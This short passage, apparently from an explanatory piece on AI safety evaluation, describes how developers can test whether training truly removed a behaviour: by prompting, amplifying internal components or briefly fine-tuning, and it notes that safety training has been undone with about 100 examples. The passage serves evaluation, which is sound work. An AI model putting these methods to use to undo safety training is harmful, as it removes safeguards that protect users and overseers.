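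Developers should also try to restore the old behaviour by changing prompts, amplifying components or briefly fine-tuning on examples of it. Lee and colleagues note that others have undone safety training with as few as 100 examples. Quick recovery suggests that training left the old capability in place, but a model that never had the behaviour might learn it just as quickly, so developers should fine-tune one on the same examples for comparison. Even if every attempt fails, another method may still restore the behaviour.
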